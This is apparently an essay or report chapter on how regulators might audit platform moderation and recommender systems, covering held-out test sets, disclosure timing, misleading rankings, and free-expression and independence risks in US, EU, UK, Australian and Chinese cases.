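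A 2019 report on demographic differences covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers, tested on about 18 million photographs. Many of the algorithms wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times more often for some groups than for others. But the size of this gap varied widely between algorithms, and the most accurate ones generally had smaller gaps. A buyer could therefore choose a better product, and a developer could not easily argue that large gaps were unavoidable.

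In NIST's 2014 tests, the best algorithm failed to find the right person in about 4% of searches of a large database. By 2018 the figure was 0.2%. NIST attributed the improvement mainly to a new generation of neural networks, so the tests do not show how much publishing the results contributed. The published results did let everyone see which developers had kept up.

A platform regulator could copy NIST's common test, secret items and regular schedule, but it would have to change other parts. NIST's tests are voluntary, and Amazon did not submit its software for the 2019 report. NIST also does not set a pass mark, and the version a company submits may differ from the one it sells. A regulator could require participation, publish a limit and check the tested version against the platform's logs.

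Moderation is also harder to score than face recognition, because reviewers can disagree about whether a joke is hate speech, while whether two photographs show the same person is a matter of fact. Recommender systems are even less suited to repeated public comparison, because each one depends on its own users and videos, and a regulator cannot run TikTok's ranking model on YouTube's catalogue. Such comparisons would therefore work best for narrower tasks, such as recognising known scripts for sexual extortion or answering questions about voting deadlines.

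### Reasons to withhold information

The more a regulator publishes about a test, the easier it is for a company to prepare for that test alone. Suppose the regulator publishes 1,000 of its test posts and keeps another 1,000 of the same difficulty secret. If a classifier labels 97% of the published posts correctly but only 88% of the secret ones, the gap of nine percentage points (with a margin of error of about 2.3 points) suggests that the company tuned it to the published posts. The score on the secret posts is still the fairer measure. But running secret posts through a platform's own system reveals them to the company, so the regulator has to write new ones for every retest, which adds to the cost.

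Security is a stronger reason for delay. If an audit finds that replacing one letter with a number lets violent threats through a filter, publishing the trick would help people who send threats. Security researchers commonly give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they disclose the details. A regulator could publish at once that the filter misses 40% of disguised threats, and describe the disguise after the fix or after 90 days, whichever comes first. If the company cannot fix the flaw in that time, the regulator may have to withhold the details for longer, but users should still learn that the filter is unreliable.

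League tables can mislead even when every figure in them is correct. Two platforms might each wrongly remove 2% of plainly worded posts and 20% of ironic ones. If 10% of the first platform's posts are ironic and 30% of the second's are, their overall error rates are 3.8% and 7.4%. The second looks almost twice as bad, although both have the same error rate on each kind of post. The regulator can correct for this by calculating both rates for the same mix of posts. It should also group platforms whose results differ by less than the margin of error instead of ranking them. Where the tasks differ, as with two companies' feeds, it should not publish a ranking.

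The hardest objection to answer is that companies will tell auditors less if they expect their disclosures to appear in the news. An order can compel a platform to hand over an existing study, but a manager who fears publication may cancel the next one. Engineers may also discuss problems by phone instead of writing memos. Groves reports that auditors name access to data as their greatest obstacle, even when the records exist.

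A regulator can reduce this risk by promising to keep raw internal documents out of the public tier, and by treating a company more leniently if it finds, reports and fixes a fault itself. There is a precedent in US aviation, where pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to the space agency NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. The evaluation report could also note when a company found a fault itself. The regulator should still publish the error rate, because it matters to users whose posts the platform wrongly removed, regardless of who found the fault.

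## Whether state audits threaten free expression

An audit could let a government influence what voters read without passing a law or removing a post. Suppose a regulator reports, five weeks before an election, that a platform's feed gives the opposition a share of exposure five percentage points above its share of followers. The regulator does not order any change, but it can fine the company for other breaches, so the company's engineers quietly reduce the gap.

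Critics of state audits fear this kind of influence. Their argument has four steps:

1. Choosing which posts to show or remove is an editorial decision, like a newspaper's choice of articles.
2. A public finding of bias or unreliability presses a platform to change those decisions.
3. Regulators answer to governments.
4. Audits therefore give governments influence over lawful speech.

### Ranking as editorial judgement

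The best authority for the first step is the US Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws limiting how large platforms could moderate content. The Texas law barred platforms from removing, demoting or labeling posts because of the viewpoint expressed, and the state's governor accused the companies of silencing conservatives. The majority reasoned that Facebook and YouTube make protected expressive choices when they apply their own standards to their main feeds, and that a state may not override those choices to advance "its own vision of ideological balance". The Court did not decide whether either law was valid. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered.

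The majority also left open how the Constitution treats feeds that respond only to users' behavior. Justice Barrett asked whether a human makes an expressive choice if a platform's owners simply tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content. The US privacy group EPIC argues in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* that black-box algorithms may therefore get less protection.

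X expresses a judgement about content when it demotes posts it considers hateful, but it expresses little about any post's message when it promotes posts that get replies. Most large feeds combine both kinds of rule, so the first step of the argument, that ranking is expression, is true of only part of the system.

Measuring an editorial choice is also different from overriding it. Anyone may count how often a newspaper quotes each party, but the Texas law went much further by restricting what platforms could do. Critics reply that a count by the state has consequences that a count by a university does not.

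### When publication becomes pressure

Supporters of audits can hardly deny that published findings put pressure on companies, since they want the findings to change what companies do. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, took this pressure into account. A California law required large platforms to report twice a year whether and how they defined six kinds of content, including hate speech and disinformation. The penalty was up to $15,000 per violation per day. The court noted that a company would face a backlash whatever it reported, even if it had chosen not to define the categories.

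The court held that the law probably forced companies to state opinions on contested political questions, so it applied "strict scrutiny", under which a state must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means. Justia's *X Alleges New York's "Stop Hiding Hate" Act Impinges Free Speech* reports that a trial court ruled the law unconstitutional in March 2025.

X also sued over a New York law, calling its reporting duties a "carbon copy" of California's. In August 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan dismissed the case, The Jerusalem Post reported. He found that the law required "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about moderation policies. US law on this point remains unsettled because two courts have treated similar duties in opposite ways.

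The Ninth Circuit suggested that a state might take a narrower approach and require a company to provide a sample of removed posts without explaining why it removed them. The court did not decide whether this would be constitutional. Auditors need such a sample to estimate precision. The regulator's reviewers would then decide which removals were mistakes, so the company would not have to express an opinion, but the state would be announcing what counts as hate speech.

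A regulator can avoid much of this problem by testing a platform against the platform's own rules, as in the Larkfeed example. New York's highest court relied on a similar distinction in a case about a different state law, which covers "hateful conduct". According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Online Hate Speech Law Clears First Amendment Hurdle* (2026), the court found the law probably valid because platforms do not have to adopt the state's definition of such conduct.

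The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press warns that disclosure laws like New York's could also apply to news organisations' websites. An audit law should therefore exclude newsrooms' editorial decisions.

The Supreme Court case *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) shows when publicity becomes coercion. A Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books, but it sent distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. A distributor stopped selling the listed books, and the Court ruled against the commission. An audit report creates a similar danger if the regulator uses it to criticise lawful content and can punish the company for something else. The danger is much smaller if the report concerns a duty the legislature has already imposed.

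### Who controls the regulator

In August 2024 Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner responsible for the DSA, wrote to Elon Musk to remind him of X's duties on harmful content, shortly before Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X. The European Commission said it had not agreed to the letter's timing or wording. Even so, a politician with influence over a regulator had used the law to pressure a platform before a political interview.

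The US government has since made much broader accusations. In December 2025 it imposed visa restrictions on Breton and several civil society leaders, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused European "ideologues" of coercing American platforms to punish American viewpoints. Kaye (2026), a former UN expert on freedom of expression, rejects the charge in *The Trump Lie About Europe and Why it Matters*, saying there is no viewpoint discrimination. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* that in July 2026 US lawmakers urged Trump to open a trade investigation into the DSA and the EU's competition rules for large technology companies.

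The €120 million fine on X is poor evidence of censorship, because it punished misleading blue checkmarks and breaches of transparency duties. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) supports X's court challenge on grounds of jurisdiction and corporate liability. It objects, for example, that the Commission extended its scrutiny to Musk himself and to unrelated companies he owns.

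The dispute exposes a weakness in the EU's arrangements. The DSA requires national coordinators to be free from outside influence, but the Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, also proposes laws and negotiates trade. These other roles give it reasons to go easy on an American platform as well as to pursue one. In ABC News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026), a spokesperson says the case will not affect wider relations with Washington, but outsiders cannot easily check this.

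Ministers elsewhere also have some influence over regulators. In the UK, they can direct Ofcom to change a draft code of practice for exceptional reasons such as public safety. In Australia, the minister appoints the eSafety Commissioner, whose office has gone too far in at least one case. In 2024 it ordered X to remove a Canadian campaigner's post that misgendered an Australian transgender man. eSafety answered the free-speech objection by arguing that the post met the legal definition of cyber abuse, which requires a likely intention to cause serious harm. A tribunal disagreed and overturned the order in July 2025, more than a year later.

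China's system shows what can happen without independence. Since March 2022, services that can shape public opinion have had to file details of their recommendation algorithms, including a self-assessment, with the Cyberspace Administration. The rules contain some protections similar to Europe's, such as the right to switch off personalised recommendations, but they also require platforms to promote "mainstream" values.

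China's 2024 technical standard for chatbots is even closer to an audit. It calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, plus a separate set of questions that a chatbot should refuse, of which it must refuse at least 95%. The risks covered include incitement to subvert state power. The standard has a clear measure and threshold, but a more accurate test would only make the censorship more effective.

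### Neutrality as a condition of sale

As customers, governments can also demand unbiased AI. A US executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), requires agencies to buy only large language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The models must not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

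The order covers government purchases and states that the government should hesitate to regulate models on the private market. Vendors may meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing a model's instructions, specifications or evaluations. But if an agency ends a contract because the vendor did not comply, the vendor must pay to take the model out of service.

Some of the order's complaints describe errors that anyone could test. For example, it cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in pictures, which testers can check against the historical record. Other complaints depend on the reviewer's judgment. The concepts the order objects to include "systemic racism", so one reviewer might dismiss an answer about racial gaps in housing as dogma, while another might consider it a fair summary of the research.

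Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* contrasts Trump's order with the Biden administration's emphasis on preventing discrimination. Both administrations wanted to remove bias from the government's AI, but they disagreed about what bias was. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025) restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". That wording is more even-handed, but it leaves officials to decide what else counts as a dogma.

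The policy is now reaching contracts. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to a draft clause for federal purchases, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). In October, the government's purchasing agency issued a policy for immediate use that incorporated some of the public comments (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The Pentagon issued its own guidance the same month (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

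A later administration could keep these procedures and label different views as dogma. Before supporting any test for political bias, people should therefore ask whether they would accept it if their opponents appointed the reviewers.

### Three audits of rising difficulty

The free-expression objection is weakest against an audit of how accurately a platform removes illegal content, because legislators have already decided what is illegal and courts interpret their decisions. The main danger is that the regulator publishes only the share of illegal posts caught. The company can then improve its score by lowering its removal threshold, which also removes more lawful posts. An audit that also reports wrongful removals can protect free expression by giving people evidence of them. Lawyers should review the sample of posts, and the report should list borderline posts separately, since no court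 has ruled on most of them.

Gender gaps in the delivery of job advertisements raise a slightly harder question, because a platform could call its choice of audience editorial. In *Pittsburgh Press v. Pittsburgh Commission on Human Relations* (1973), a newspaper made a similar argument to defend sorting job advertisements into columns for men and women. The US Supreme Court ruled against it five to four, partly because the hiring discrimination the advertisements promoted was illegal. Meta's claim to editorial judgement would be even weaker if its system shows mechanics' jobs to men because it predicts they are more likely to click. A regulator can therefore reasonably limit the gap. People may still disagree about the baseline or the cost of meeting the limit, but a limit would not favor any political opinion.

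All four steps of the objection apply to an audit of political balance. The posts are lawful, the company's ranking may reflect its own standards, and the officials' superiors may benefit from the result. Any threshold implies a view of how much attention each party deserves. In the United States, a rule that forced a platform to meet such a threshold would probably fail under *Moody* if the feed applied the platform's own standards.

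A European regulator would do better to publish the feed's results under several baselines, without a verdict, than to try to derive such a threshold from the DSA's duty to address risks to elections. It could fix the publication dates years ahead and keep them away from elections, so that nobody could time a report to help a party.

A regulator's verdict would be easier to defend if the platform had made a specific promise. If a company tells users that its classifier treats insults against all political parties alike, a regulator can swap the party names in a set of posts and check whether the classifier's decisions change. The company could avoid the test by withdrawing the promise, but users would then know it had done so.

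### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | What it helps to prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria fixed by law in advance | Officials choosing a measure that gives the result they want | Legislators can write a partisan criterion |
| Independence from ministers | Orders to examine a critic's platform | Ministers may still control appointments and budgets |
| Published methods | Hidden choices about samples and labels | Few people can check them without the data |
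| Replication by outsiders | Mistakes and slanted verdicts | Outsiders need access to the evidence |
| Appeal to a court | Unlawful orders and unfair findings | Slow, and may not cover reports without penalties |
| Measurement without a prescribed outcome | The state setting the mix of political speech | Publicity can still press a company to change |

China's chatbot standard has criteria fixed in advance and published thresholds, so those two safeguards are not enough. Replication adds more protection because nobody has to trust the officials. If a regulator reported a nine-point skew and two university teams found a two-point skew in the same data, the public would have good reason to doubt the regulator. In the EU, replication is still mostly theoretical for platforms' internal data because the DSA's process for giving researchers access has started slowly.

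The rules on appeals also need to change. EU courts can generally annul only acts that are meant to have legal effects, so a company might be unable to challenge a damaging report that carried no penalty. An audit law could give companies the right to ask a court to correct such a report. Users should also be able to challenge an audit criterion that leads platforms to remove their lawful posts, because a company that finds compliance cheap has little reason to sue on their behalf.

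Finally, the law could bar the regulator from investigating or fining a company based on measurements of lawful political content. The company in the election example would then have less reason to treat the five-point gap as a threat, though it might still fear that the regulator would treat it more harshly in an unrelated case. Having a separate body measure political content would reduce that fear.
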